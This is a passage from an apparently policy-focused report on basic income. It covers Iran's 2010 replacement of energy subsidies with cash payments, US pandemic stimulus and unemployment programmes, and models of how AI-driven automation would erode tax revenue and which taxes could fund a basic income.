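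The argument about incentives is reasonable for young people who would lose benefits as they earned more, though the taxes that fund a basic income would weaken other people's incentives. The case for administrative savings is weaker because Universal Credit costs little to run. Much of Milburn's spending would go on training and support, and Lee agrees that young people need more than cash. Paying £60 a week to all of the roughly 7 million people aged 16 to 24 would cost about £22 billion a year gross. Lee accepts that some means-tested benefits would have to stay at first, and leaves open the size of the payment and how to fund it.

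AI could strengthen Lee's case. Lee argues that if Milburn's proposed AI Youth Observatory found employers recruiting fewer beginners, making young people's income depend on work or training might become unsustainable. The Youth Allowance would then require them to compete for a shrinking number of jobs. A basic income would give them money without that requirement, but they would still need a way to gain the experience that a first job used to provide.

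## Iran: ending price subsidies to pay cash to almost everyone

In December 2010 Iran ended subsidies that kept fuel, electricity, water and bread cheap. Unlike the benefits that Universal Credit replaced, people did not have to claim these subsidies. The government raised the prices severalfold and paid cash to most of the population instead. It is a rare case of a whole country ending one form of support to fund something close to a basic income.

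The payment was regular and unconditional, but it went to the head of each household, usually a man, rather than to each person. It was also too small to live on, so it was at most a partial basic income.

### Who benefited from cheap energy

Before the reform, petrol cost about 10 US cents a litre and diesel less than 2 cents. *Iran's subsidy reform from promise to disappointment* (Salehi-Isfahani, 2014) puts the subsidy at $70 billion a year or more. That was nearly 20% of GDP, according to an early 2011 Brookings article, *Iran*. Official estimates exceeded $100 billion.

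Most of this subsidy was the difference between what state companies charged for energy at home and the much higher price it would have fetched abroad, rather than government spending. Ending it therefore brings in money only when customers pay the higher prices or the country can export the fuel they stop using.

A person in the richest tenth received about 2.5 times as much subsidy as one in the poorest tenth, and about 15 times as much petrol subsidy. But the subsidised goods took up over 6% of the poorest tenth's spending and only 2% of the richest tenth's, so higher prices alone would have hurt poor people most relative to their spending. An equal payment could more than compensate them. For example, if a poor person loses 100 and a rich person loses 250, sharing the 350 equally leaves the poor person 75 better off. The same pattern appeared in the Belgian simulation when a basic income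 replaced tax reliefs.

### Less than a year from law to cash

President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government first wanted to pay only poorer people. In late 2008 it asked households to declare their incomes and assets, then sorted them into three groups. The poorest 40% would receive the most, the next 30% less, and the richest 30% nothing. So many households objected to their group that the government discarded about 15 million forms and offered everyone the same amount (Karshenas and Tabatabai, *Universal Basic Income by Default*, 2019).

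| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 January 2010 | Parliament passes the law |
| 19 October to 11 November 2010 | The government puts two months' money into household accounts, province by province, and freezes it |
| 19 December 2010 | Energy prices rise and households can withdraw the money |
| May 2011 | More than 70 million of about 75 million people have registered |

Families had to apply, list their members and open a bank account, but nobody checked their income. Banks opened an estimated 16 million new accounts. On the eve of the price rise, 61 million people were due to receive the money, and people who registered later could get back-payments. These details come from *Iran–The Chronicles of the Subsidy Reform*, an IMF working paper by Guillaume, Zytek and Farzin (2011). Farzin was the deputy minister in charge of the reform, so the paper is more reliable on procedure than on whether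 the reform was a good idea.

The government put the cash in Iranians' accounts before raising prices, but froze it until the increases took effect. This helped win support because people could see the money and knew they would get it when prices went up. The government also warned people not to protest. On the first day withdrawals were allowed, households took out only 0.5% of the funds.

The price of rationed petrol rose from 1,000 to 4,000 rials a litre, the price of diesel rose ninefold and the price of bread doubled. Electricity and gas cost more per unit as use increased, which protected households that used little. The cash payment was 455,000 rials a month per person, about $45 at the time. This was 28% of median household income per person, and a family of four received 60% of the minimum wage. In 2011 the payments covered about 80% of spending in the poorest tenth of rural households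 and 5% in the richest tenth of urban ones.

### Why the higher prices did not cover the payments

Parliament had planned a much smaller payment. The law limited extra revenue in the first year to 200 trillion rials, or $20 billion. Up to half could go to households, with 30% for businesses and 20% for the government's own costs. Karshenas and Tabatabai calculate that this implied a payment of about $17 a month per person.

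The government got around the first-year revenue limit by waiting until December to raise prices. Because the Iranian year starts in March, it could collect much of the year's permitted revenue in three months and pay it out over the same period. But the payments continued at the same rate after March. Paying 455,000 rials a month to 70 million people costs 382 trillion rials a year, nearly twice the first-year limit. Guillaume and colleagues estimated that quadrupling the petrol price would bring in about 81 trillion rials a year, including the value of the fuel saved, or about a fifth of the cost of the payments.

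In the first full year the payments cost 6.1% of GDP, and the agency responsible for them ran short by about 1.6% of GDP. In 2012–13 it collected 302.8 trillion rials and paid out 413.2 trillion, so its revenue covered 73% of the cost. The government filled the gap by borrowing from the central bank, in effect printing money. The payments left little money for businesses. In January 2017 the head of Iran's planning organisation warned that the savings from cutting subsidies still did not cover the payments, according to MEES, an energy news service.

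Economists disagree about how much inflation Iran caused by printing money to fund the payments. Salehi-Isfahani argues that it pushed up prices and turned the salaried middle class against the reform. But the first surge in inflation, which reached an annual rate of 40%, soon faded. Later surges followed sanctions on Iran's oil exports and the collapse of its currency, and a state housing programme required even more printed money than the payments did. Karshenas and Tabatabai point out that state utilities kept some of the revenue from higher prices to cover their own losses. Counting that money, they estimate that households received about 90% of what the reform raised. The shortfall therefore arose partly because the utilities kept this revenue, though the payment was still far higher than parliament's plan allowed.

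### What inflation did to a fixed payment

The payment stayed at 455,000 rials while prices rose. Its value in 2010 money is:

455,000 × 100 / price index

| Year | Price index | Value in 2010 rials | Share of original value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 455,000 | 100% |
| 2012 | 158 | 288,000 | 63% |
| 2014 | 247 | 184,000 | 40% |
| 2017 | 331 | 137,000 | 30% |

This is an average inflation rate of about 19% a year. At 2% inflation, the payment would have kept 87% of its value over the same seven years. By the end of 2018, after the United States had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran, the payment was worth less than $5 at the unofficial exchange rate.

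To keep up with prices, the monthly payment would have had to reach about 1.5 million rials per person by 2017. The revenue that funded it was also losing value, because energy prices were fixed in rials too. They fell by more than 60% relative to other prices in just over three years, so much of the old subsidy came back. The law was meant to bring further price rises, but parliament blocked them as inflation grew. When the next government raised energy prices in 2014, it did not raise the payment. A law can link a basic income to prices, output or capital income, but the revenue that funds it has to grow as well.

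### Poverty and employment

Salehi-Isfahani found from household surveys that the share of people living below a poverty line of $5 a day, adjusted for the cost of living in Iran, fell from 10.2% in 2009 to 7.8% in 2010, 5.2% in 2011 and 5.1% in 2012. The payments cannot explain the whole drop because they had only just begun in 2010.

The pattern of gains is better evidence. Between 2009 and 2012, inflation-adjusted spending per person rose by 30% at the 10th percentile, stayed about the same in the middle of the distribution and fell by 7% near the top. An equal payment funded by higher energy prices would have roughly this effect, and it is hard to think of another reason why poor people did so well in a stagnant economy. But poverty in Tehran rose from 2.8% to 4.4% in 2012, and by 2015 about half of the initial fall in inequality across the country had reversed.

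Many Iranians believed that the cash made poor people work less. *Cash transfers and labor supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) tested this with surveys that followed the same households over time. About 30% of households had registered too late to be paid in the first three months. If the cash discouraged work, the households that already had it should have reduced their work relative to the latecomers, but work changed by similar amounts in both groups.

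The study also compared households by how much the payment mattered to them, since an equal payment matters more to a poor household. After subtracting higher energy bills, it was worth 44.3% of income to the poorest fifth and 3.2% to the richest, according to IGC's *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?*, a summary by the same two economists. Households for which the payment was a larger share of their budget did not reduce their hours or leave the workforce. Women and self-employed men worked more. The economists suggest that the money may have helped women pay for childcare or transport, and helped the self-employed expand their businesses. However, an earlier version of the study found that people in their twenties worked less, possibly because more of them were studying.

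These results are encouraging but cover a short period. The latecomers could expect back-payments, so they may already have felt richer, although Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei point out that poor families would have struggled to borrow against the money. Official figures show that the share of women in the workforce fell from 12.1% in 2009 to 10.0% in 2011. Karshenas and Tabatabai suspect that paying male household heads contributed to the fall, though a weak economy could have had the same effect.

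The American trial of $1,000 a month did find a fall in employment, but Iran's evidence comes from a national programme in a much poorer country, where a lack of cash may stop people from working. Iran also funded its payment without taxing earnings. Higher fuel prices reduce what wages can buy, but they do not take a direct share of each extra rial earned, as the income taxes in the European plans would.

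### Later exclusions and food vouchers

In 2016 parliament ordered the government to limit the payment to needy households, which would have excluded about 24 million people. The government was reluctant to do this before an election and removed only 5 million. It then had to restore payments to 1.5 million of them whom it had removed by mistake. It planned to remove millions more in 2018, but dropped the idea after protests in about a hundred cities.

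Later governments cut other subsidies and compensated only selected households. In May 2022 Iran stopped giving importers of food and other basic goods cheap foreign currency, and used the savings for cash payments. In 2023 it introduced electronic food vouchers.

By autumn 2026, a US blockade and sanctions were straining the economy and the government was preparing larger food vouchers, according to *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026) in the Indonesian newspaper Republika. In October, Miller (2026) reported in *Iran Regime’s Unfulfilled Food Voucher Promises Leave Millions Facing Exclusion*, on Iran News Update, a site opposed to the Iranian government, that the promised increase was late and that stricter rules could exclude 15 million people. Aslani (2026), in *From Removing Preferential Currency Rates to Raising Gasoline Prices*, blamed the latest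 subsidy cuts for adding to inflation.

In November, *Iran’s Soaring Food Inflation and Medicine Crisis Push Workers and Pensioners Deeper* (Amiri, 2026), from the same site, put food inflation above 113%. At that annual rate, a voucher fixed in rials would lose more than half its buying power for food in a year. *Iran Turns to Advance Payments of Welfare Benefits as US Predicts 25%* (Hakam, 2026) reported that the government had also started a scheme that lets people borrow against future welfare payments. Like advances on Universal Credit, these loans help families buy food now but leave them with less later.

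### Why a price is easier to cancel than a benefit

A price subsidy has no claimants, so Iran could end it by raising petrol and utility prices, without sending notices, reassessing anyone's disability or working out a top-up for each household. Removing people from the cash payment was much harder because officials had to decide each household's case. They had to restore payments to 30% of the people they removed in the first round.

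Ending a price subsidy is still politically difficult. Bolivia and Pakistan tried to raise energy prices within days of Iran's increase, but gave up because of public opposition. Iran had planned to raise the diesel price 22-fold, but truckers' protests limited the increase to ninefold. Iran also sold discounted fuel to farmers and some businesses. Such concessions leave less money for the cash payments.

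Few rich countries have energy subsidies on Iran's scale. The closest equivalent in the European plans is the tax-free allowance, which a government can also abolish without closing individual claims. Unemployment and disability benefits are different because each claimant has a recorded right to a particular amount.

India also considered replacing subsidies with cash payments but did not do so. The *Economic Survey* of January 2017 put forward for discussion a payment of 7,620 rupees a year, which the finance ministry estimated would reduce poverty to 0.5%. Paying three quarters of the population would have cost 4.9% of GDP, while subsidies for food, fuel and fertiliser, together with others that mainly helped the middle class, came to only about 3%. Some of these subsidies would also have been harder to cancel than Iran's cheap petrol, because poor families had ration cards that entitled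 them to a set amount of cheap grain. In 2019 India began paying 6,000 rupees a year to farming families instead, while keeping its food and fertiliser subsidies.

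## The United States in 2020: paying people after the jobs had gone

Iran took almost a year to get from its subsidy law to the first cash withdrawals. The United States had no such preparation when the Covid-19 pandemic closed much of its economy in March 2020. The National Employment Law Project (NELP), an American group that campaigns for workers' rights, reports in *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) that new claims for unemployment benefit jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, almost ten times the previous record.

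On 27 March Congress passed the CARES Act, which sent people money through two channels. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, made one-off payments to most of the population. The states, which run unemployment insurance, paid larger benefits to more people. Neither measure replaced an existing benefit, and the government borrowed the money. But the same law started both on the same day, so they allow an unusually direct comparison of two ways to pay people once mass unemployment has begun.

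### Two weeks or two months

Congress authorised two more rounds of one-off payments, in December 2020 and March 2021. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives the dates and amounts in *Stimulus Checks*.

| Round | Law | First payments | Maximum amount | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 March 2020 | 10 April 2020 | $1,200 per adult, $500 per child | 168.2 million | $280 billion |
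| 2 | 27 December 2020 | 29 December 2020 | $600 per person | 152.4 million | $147.9 billion |
| 3 | 11 March 2021 | 17 March 2021 | $1,400 per person | 175.8 million | $409.6 billion |

The first round of stimulus payments took 14 days to start, the second took two and the third took six. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's audit *COVID-19* (2021) found that states took much longer to start the three new unemployment programmes in the CARES Act.

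- A supplement added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit until the end of July 2020. States took 25 days on average to make their first payment.
- Pandemic Unemployment Assistance covered people outside ordinary insurance, such as the self-employed, contractors and people with a short work record. It took 38 days.
- An extension gave 13 more weeks to people who had used up their ordinary benefits. It took 50 days.

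The quickest state took 3 days to pay its first claim under one of these programmes, and the slowest took 111. Many people waited longer than the first claimant in their state. The federal standard for ordinary claims is for 87% of people to get their first payment within 21 days, or 14 in states that make claimants wait a week. None of the 12 states the auditors studied closely could show that it had met this standard for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance.

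Unemployment insurance delivered far more money to each person it reached than the one-off payments did. All the unemployment programmes together paid about $878 billion between April 2020 and September 2022, according to GAO. The Century Foundation, a think tank, counts 53 million recipients, so the average was roughly $16,600 each. The one-off payments reached about 165 million people, but a single adult without children could get at most $3,200 from all three rounds. That is a little over three months of Andrew Yang's proposed basic income.

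### Why the tax authority was faster, and whom it missed

The IRS could work out most payments without applications because it already held tax returns for most households, and the law let it use those from 2018 or 2019. These showed each household's income and children, and often the bank account that had received its last refund. The IRS sent the money by direct deposit where it could, and otherwise by cheque or debit card.

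The payments were not a basic income, because people with high incomes received less or nothing. According to GAO, the full amount went to single people with incomes up to $75,000 and couples with incomes up to $150,000. In the first round, the payment shrank by 5 cents for each dollar above the limit, so a single person without children got nothing above $99,000. The IRS also used incomes from earlier years, so someone who earned $120,000 in 2019 and lost the job in March 2020 received nothing that spring and had to claim the money on a tax return the following year. A payment with no income test would have avoided this problem.

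Millions of people did not file tax returns, usually because their incomes were too low. In April 2020 the Treasury estimated that 30 million people had not received their money, as reported in WISH-TV's *GAO*. The government already knew how to pay 16 million of them because they received Social Security or railroad pensions. The other 14 million were on neither the tax nor the pension rolls. The IRS set up an online form for them, but only 5.3 million had used it by the end of July, leaving at least 8.7 million who might still be owed a payment.

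The IRS then wrote to about 9 million people. In May 2021, more than a year after the first payments, the Treasury's tax inspector still identified as many as 10 million who might be eligible. GAO criticised the IRS for having no further plans to contact them. It found that people without bank accounts, homeless people, people with little internet access and families with mixed immigration status were also likely to have trouble getting paid on time. The first two rounds excluded adults whom someone else claimed as dependants, including many students.

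The IRS also sent $1.4 billion to more than a million dead people, because its lawyers had concluded that the law allowed payments to anyone who had filed a return for 2018 or 2019, according to Tax Notes' *Chief Counsel Advice Enabled Stimulus for the Dead, GAO Says* (2020). Security Magazine's *$1.4 billion in COVID-19 stimulus checks went to deceased people* reported that the IRS had the full set of official death records, but the Treasury office that sends out payments did not. A fault in the online form also cost 445,000 people the extra money for their children.

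These mistakes were small for a programme of this size. Payments to dead people made up about 0.5% of the money sent by then, and GAO put the overall rate of improper payments at around 2%. But a monthly basic income would need a more current list. About three million people die in the United States each year. If monthly payments of $1,000 continued for three months after each death, they would cost about $9 billion a year, minus whatever the government recovered.

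### Why the states struggled

A state normally decides an unemployment claim by checking the claimant's past wages against employers' records and asking why the job ended. Between 28 March and 1 August 2020, the states received more than 57 million initial claims, compared with 11 million in all of 2019. They had to process these claims while building three new programmes, and they complained that federal guidance arrived late and kept changing.

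Their computers made this harder. In a later study of eight states, GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) found that six were still replacing systems between 7 and about 50 years old. States that had already modernised started Pandemic Unemployment Assistance 8 days sooner on average than those still planning to, and the 13-week extension 15 days sooner. But they started the $600 supplement no faster, and 8 days is a modest gain when the average wait was 38, so new computers alone would not have solved the problem. The 12 closely studied states also had to recruit and train new staff remotely as they went from an average of 816 staff to almost 3,000, including contractors, by the end of July.

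Congress chose a flat $600 weekly supplement partly because many states could not quickly reprogram their systems to pay a share of each person's old wages. Low-paid workers could therefore receive more than their old wages. Someone who had earned $600 a week and qualified for a $300 ordinary benefit now received $900. Many politicians feared that this would stop people from going back to work. A GAO review of studies found only a limited effect, according to testimony reproduced in InsuranceNewsNet's *House Education & Labor Subcommittee Issues Statement From GAO Director Costa*.

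Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was the hardest programme to check because self-employed people have no employer who can confirm their wages or the loss of their work. States therefore let applicants certify their own eligibility at first, and criminals applied with stolen identities. Of the 50 states that answered the auditors' questions, 20 had not carried out all the required checks, such as comparing claims with employers' lists of new staff.

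GAO estimates in *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15%, of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. The Department of Labor thinks this is too high. By May 2023, states had identified $55.8 billion in overpayments of all kinds and recovered $6.8 billion. The government therefore cannot count on paying first and recovering mistaken payments later.

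A basic income would end false claims about lost jobs, but people could still make claims with stolen identities. The low error rate of the one-off payments is encouraging, but much of this is probably due to the tax records used to make them. An online form open to anyone missing from those records would be an obvious target for fraud.

### Monthly payments for children

The law of March 2021 also created the closest thing the United States has had to a national basic income for children. For one year, it raised an existing tax credit and gave the full amount to families with little or no income, who had previously received less or nothing. From July to December the IRS paid half of the credit in monthly instalments of up to $300 for each child under six and $250 for each older child. Families could claim the other half on their next tax return. Like the one-off payments, the credit was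 smaller for people with high incomes.

The first instalment went out on 15 July, four months after the law passed. That was slower than the one-off payments, but quick for a new monthly benefit that reached about 84% of American children. The six instalments cost $93.5 billion. GAO cites surveys by the Census Bureau and the Federal Reserve in which families reported less financial hardship and less difficulty affording food.

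The Census Bureau's broader measure of poverty, which counts tax credits and benefits as income, put child poverty at 9.7% in 2020, 5.2% in 2021 and 12.4% in 2022. The credit caused only part of that swing, because the third one-off payment also arrived in 2021. Monthly estimates from Columbia University better isolate the credit's effect. They show child poverty rising from 12.1% in December 2021, when the last instalment arrived, to 17% in January 2022.

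The payments ended because Congress had authorised them for only a year. The House of Representatives passed an extension in November 2021, but the bill failed in the Senate, where Democrats needed all their own votes and could not get them. By then the IRS had a working payment system, and there was evidence that the money reduced hardship. The payments still lapsed, which is a reason to doubt that an emergency payment will grow into a permanent basic income.

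### Borrowing and inflation

The broadcaster VOA reported that some Republicans resisted a second round of payments because the federal debt had passed $26 trillion by the summer of 2020. Still, there is a good argument for borrowing in a temporary emergency. The government spends heavily for a year or two, then people return to work, tax revenue recovers, and the government can spread the cost over decades. At an interest rate of 3%, borrowing the $931 billion spent on the one-off and child payments would cost about $28 billion a year in interest.

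Borrowing works badly for a permanent payment. If the government borrowed $931 billion every year, its annual interest bill would grow by $28 billion each year and reach $280 billion after a decade, not counting interest on the interest. The gross cost of a basic income as large as Yang's would be about three times that $931 billion each year. Fast economic growth would make a larger debt easier to carry, but a government that did not expect lost jobs to return would still need a lasting source of revenue.

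Economists also disagree about how much the pandemic spending raised prices. American prices rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that government support had added about three percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and the economist Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the initial surge to energy and food prices and to shortages of goods such as cars. These findings are partly compatible, since generous payments increase demand for goods that are already scarce. Timing also matters, because the third and largest round of payments went out after unemployment had fallen from almost 15% in April 2020 to about 6%.

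A basic income in an automated economy may carry less risk of inflation than this experience suggests. In 2020 people stopped producing things because it was dangerous to go to work. If AI took over their jobs, output would continue and might grow, so there would be more for people to buy with the money. If taxes funded the basic income, they would also reduce some people's spending power, which borrowing does not do. Rents in popular cities could still rise, because AI does not create more land there.

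### How ready is the system in 2026?

There is no mass unemployment now. New unemployment claims fell to 181,000 in the last week of November 2026, the lowest since May 1969, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). Employers are laying off few people but also hiring slowly, which mostly hurts those who are out of work or looking for a first job.

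Unemployment insurance does little for many of these people. In February 2026, 7.57 million Americans were unemployed and 1.85 million people were on state unemployment benefits, about 24% as many (NELP, 2026). Part of the gap is intentional, because the insurance is not designed for people who have never worked or who left a job by choice.

But the system also misses many people who lost their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Characteristics of Unemployment Insurance Applicants and Benefit Recipients* (2023), the most recent official survey, found that in 2022, 37% of unemployed people who had lost a job or finished a temporary one had applied for benefits. Of those applicants, 59% had received them, or about 22% of the whole group. Only 8% of unemployed people aged 16 to 24 who had worked in the past year had applied. More than half of all those who had not applied thought they were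 ineligible. Overall, the survey found that nearly three quarters of unemployed people had not applied, and experts told Fortune (2026) that this still holds.

The amount and duration of unemployment benefits depend heavily on the state. According to the Department of Labor (2026), the average benefit in the year to July 2026 was $492 a week, and 36% of recipients used up their entitlement before finding work. At $492 a week, the usual maximum of 26 weeks provides about $12,800, slightly more than a year of a $1,000 monthly basic income. Florida pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, or $3,300. During 2025 Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4% to 4.3%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by almost 13%. In Oregon, where unemployment rose by a similar amount, the number of recipients rose by 18%.

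In May 2026, The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence* reported that labour experts considered the safety net a poor match for the workers AI is most likely to displace. Recent graduates have usually not worked long enough to qualify for unemployment benefits. Gig workers and contractors are again excluded from those benefits, because the pandemic programme that covered them was temporary and later attempts to make it permanent failed. A federal programme that retrained workers displaced by foreign trade expired in 2022. Congress has also made it harder for people without jobs to get food stamps and Medicaid. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, disputes that AI will replace workers and expects it to make them more productive.

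The administrative problems of 2020 also remain. In June 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) still listed unemployment insurance as a high-risk programme. The Department of Labor had not finished its reform plan or shown that it had measured how well the states' computers perform. The programme's improper payments came to $5.6 billion in the 2025 financial year, or 14.9% of spending, according to Miller's Federal News Network report, *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025* (2026). The department's inspector general is also investigating how states used $204 million meant for new technology. State agencies still face a high risk of fraud, according to Evermore and Parker's survey in *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity* (2026).

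Four Democratic senators introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) in October. It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits, cover more kinds of workers and create a separate allowance for jobseekers. Benefits would last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). The New York Post opinion article *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026) had warned in May that new schemes of this sort would repeat the fraud of the pandemic. It argued for reforming the more than 90 means-tested programmes on which the federal government spends $1.2 trillion a year.

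The warning about fraud is fair for any programme that starts in a hurry and takes applicants at their word, and it is also a reason to build the checks while claims are low. NELP makes a similar point about 2020, when the crisis arrived before anyone could attempt thorough reform. Even if Congress passed the bill immediately, states would have until January 2028 to introduce the 26-week minimum.

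## How automation erodes the taxes that pay for benefits

The United States could borrow for its temporary pandemic payments, but a permanent basic income would need lasting revenue. European governments get much of their revenue from taxes on wages, and AI could shift income from workers to the owners of machines and software.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how automation would affect the budgets of the 27 EU countries. It uses 2023 data and keeps tax rates constant, so the results show the gap that governments would have to close.

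### What one lost point of labour share costs

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. In the EU it was about 52% of value added, a measure of output slightly smaller than GDP. The model's budget equation expresses every amount as a share of value added:

*D* = *E* − *wL* − *k*(1 − *L*) − *c*(1 − *E*) − *R*

- *D* is the government's deficit, leaving out interest on its debt.
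- *E* is spending on public services such as health care and education.
- *L* is the labour share, and *w* is the tax rate on it, including social contributions.
- 1 − *L* is the share that goes to capital, and *k* is the tax rate on it.
- 1 − *E* is private consumption, and *c* is the tax rate on it.
- *R* is all other taxes minus all other spending, including cash benefits.

The deficit is what governments spend on public services, minus taxes on labour, capital and consumption, minus whatever the rest of the budget contributes.

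EU governments taxed labour income at 37.0% and capital income at 19.6%. When €100 moves from wages to capital, the tax on it falls from €37.00 to €19.60. If labour's share of value added falls by one percentage point, governments therefore lose revenue equal to 0.174% of value added, or €1.74 billion a year for each €1 trillion.

The difference between the two tax rates ranges from about 7 percentage points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg to 29 in Slovakia. The same shift in income would therefore cost Slovakia about four times as much, relative to its economy, as it would cost either of the other two countries.

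### Whether growth can make up for it

In the main scenario, the share of private-sector tasks done by machines rises by 5 points, from about 54% to 59%. In public services it rises half as much, from 22% to 25%. Using a machine for a newly automated task initially costs 20% less than paying a worker. The scenario assumes that companies can rent any amount of extra capital at the same price and that every displaced worker finds another job. Wages rise by 2.8% and capital income by 23%, so labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 points.

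This is an illustration, not a forecast. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues cite research showing that the labour share of companies worldwide fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012. AI could cause a similar fall much faster.

The deficit then depends on what governments do with public services.

| | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 12.3% | 14.0% |
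| Effect of income shifting to capital (points of value added) | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Effect of spending on services (points) | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| **Change in the deficit (points)** | **+0.87** | **−1.54** |

If public services follow demand, people get about 11% more of them as the economy grows. Tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy, which explains nearly all of the rise in the deficit. If governments provide the same number of school places and hospital treatments, these take up a smaller share of a larger economy and the deficit falls. But private consumption would grow by 17%, and voters might reasonably want better schools and hospitals too. Services could grow by 7.3% without raising the deficit.

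Even if public services were automated as fast as the private sector, the deficit would still rise by 0.92 points, because the extra income would go to owners of capital while demand for services grew.

At this scale, a fairly small tax increase would close the gap. Raising the tax rate on capital income from 19.6% to about 21.3% would cover the 0.87 points if investors did not react, as the model assumes.

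These results also assume that cash benefits, including pensions, grow as fast as the economy. Such benefits cost 17.6% of value added in 2023. If governments raised them only in line with prices, their cost would fall by about 2.0 points of value added. If governments raised them in line with wages, it would fall by about 1.5 points. Either saving is larger than the 0.87-point rise in the deficit. But the saving would come from pensioners and other claimants, whose benefits would grow by at most 2.8% while the economy grew by 12%. A government that replaced price-linked benefits with a basic income linked to output would give up this saving.

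### What unemployment would add

The model does not include a rise in unemployment, which is its most important limit for anyone planning for mass job losses. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they probably understate the pressure on budgets as a result.

Suppose an employer spends €50,000 a year on a worker, including taxes, then replaces the worker with a machine, and the €50,000 goes to the machine's owner instead. At the EU's average tax rates, tax revenue falls from €18,500 to €9,800, a loss of €8,700. If the worker finds no other job and claims €15,000 in benefits, the government is €23,700 worse off, almost three times the tax loss alone.

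*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes job losses in two of its four scenarios for the American federal budget. In the more severe one, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points over 30 years and the share of adults in the workforce falls by 4 points. Productivity grows one percentage point faster each year, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population.

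Federal debt still ends up lower than in the official forecast, by 49% of GDP. The reduction would be 94% of GDP if the government taxed the extra income at 25.9%, the average rate for rich households, instead of the 15% that Dynan and colleagues assume for capital. As in Europe, much of the improvement depends on spending growing more slowly than the economy, which accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in a milder scenario without job losses. Dynan and colleagues only list a basic income as a possible response, so their estimate does not include its cost.

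A basic income would cost much more than the tax revenue lost directly to automation. Even if the EU's labour share halved, from 52% to 26%, taxing the shifted income at capital rates instead of labour rates would reduce revenue by about 4.5% of value added. A basic income at the poverty line has a gross cost of about 30% of national income in rich countries, by the ILO paper's estimate.

### Which taxes could pay for a basic income

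Raising taxes on wages would work less and less well as wages shrank. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labour could raise. A higher rate takes more from each hour of work, but people work fewer hours. If *L* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people respond to lower take-home pay, the maximum revenue as a share of output is:

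*L* / (1 + *εL*)

With *ε* at 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when labour receives 60% of output, 26% when labour receives 30%, and less than 10% when labour receives 10%. Reaching these limits would require tax rates of 77%, 87% and 95%, so the practical limits are much lower. The United States now collects about 25% of GDP from all its taxes.

Several other taxes could replace this revenue.

| Tax on | Effect on investment | Ways to avoid it | As wages shrink |
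|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Lowers the reward for saving and investing | Moving money or profits abroad | Revenue grows |
| Computing hardware and robots | Makes AI equipment more expensive | Building data centres abroad | Revenue grows while hardware is scarce |
| AI usage | Small if businesses are exempt | Buying from foreign providers | Revenue may fade as AI gets cheaper |
| Consumption | Small | Undeclared sales | Revenue holds up while people buy most of the output |
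| Land | None if the tax leaves out buildings | Few, because land cannot move | Revenue stays limited |

#### Consumption

Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes while people still consume most of what the economy produces. Anyone who spends money pays these taxes, whether the money came from a job, shares or an inheritance, and they don't change the reward for saving.

Suppose someone can spend €100 today or invest it at 7% a year and spend €197 in ten years. A 25% consumption tax takes a fifth of the money in either case (€25 of every €125), so waiting still almost doubles what the person can buy. A 30% tax on capital income would cut the return to 4.9% a year and the final sum to €161, which makes investing less attractive.

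By one estimate, a consumption tax of about 37.5% could raise as much as all current American taxes. By the same arithmetic, a basic income costing 10% of GDP would add another 15 percentage points to the rate. The tax would also reduce what the basic income could buy. At a rate of 25%, €1,000 would buy goods worth €800 before tax. People who live on savings could also buy less, even if they had already paid income tax on the money.

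A consumption tax also collects little from owners who reinvest nearly everything they earn. If AI systems eventually absorbed much of the economy's output through reinvestment, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best tax rate is about 4% a year, the same rate at which people are assumed to discount the future.

#### Capital, computing power and AI usage

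In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) put more weight on capital taxes. They expect that once AI can do all essential work, most income will go to the owners of the physical capital it needs, such as computing hardware and robots. Taxing that income and sharing the revenue equally would reduce inequality more reliably than a consumption tax. Giving everyone a share of the capital itself would go further, since people would own the source of the income.

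The two papers disagree partly because they measure different things. Growiec and colleagues compare the effects on inequality and assume that people will keep saving enough for the economy to grow. Korinek and Lockwood also count the investment that a capital tax would discourage. How much this matters depends on the size of the tax. In the main EU scenario, closing the deficit would require raising the capital tax rate by less than two percentage points, but a basic income with a gross cost of 10% of value added would require raising it by about 19 points, roughly doubling the rate.

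Capital is also easier to move than workers. Growiec and colleagues warn that without international agreement, technology companies could shift profits to tax havens. Wossnig (2026) uses earlier research in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* to estimate that a 2% annual wealth tax would shrink declared wealth by about 1.5% and eventually lead households to move about 4% of their shareholdings abroad. Most of the revenue would remain, but companies may be able to move profits more easily than families can relocate.

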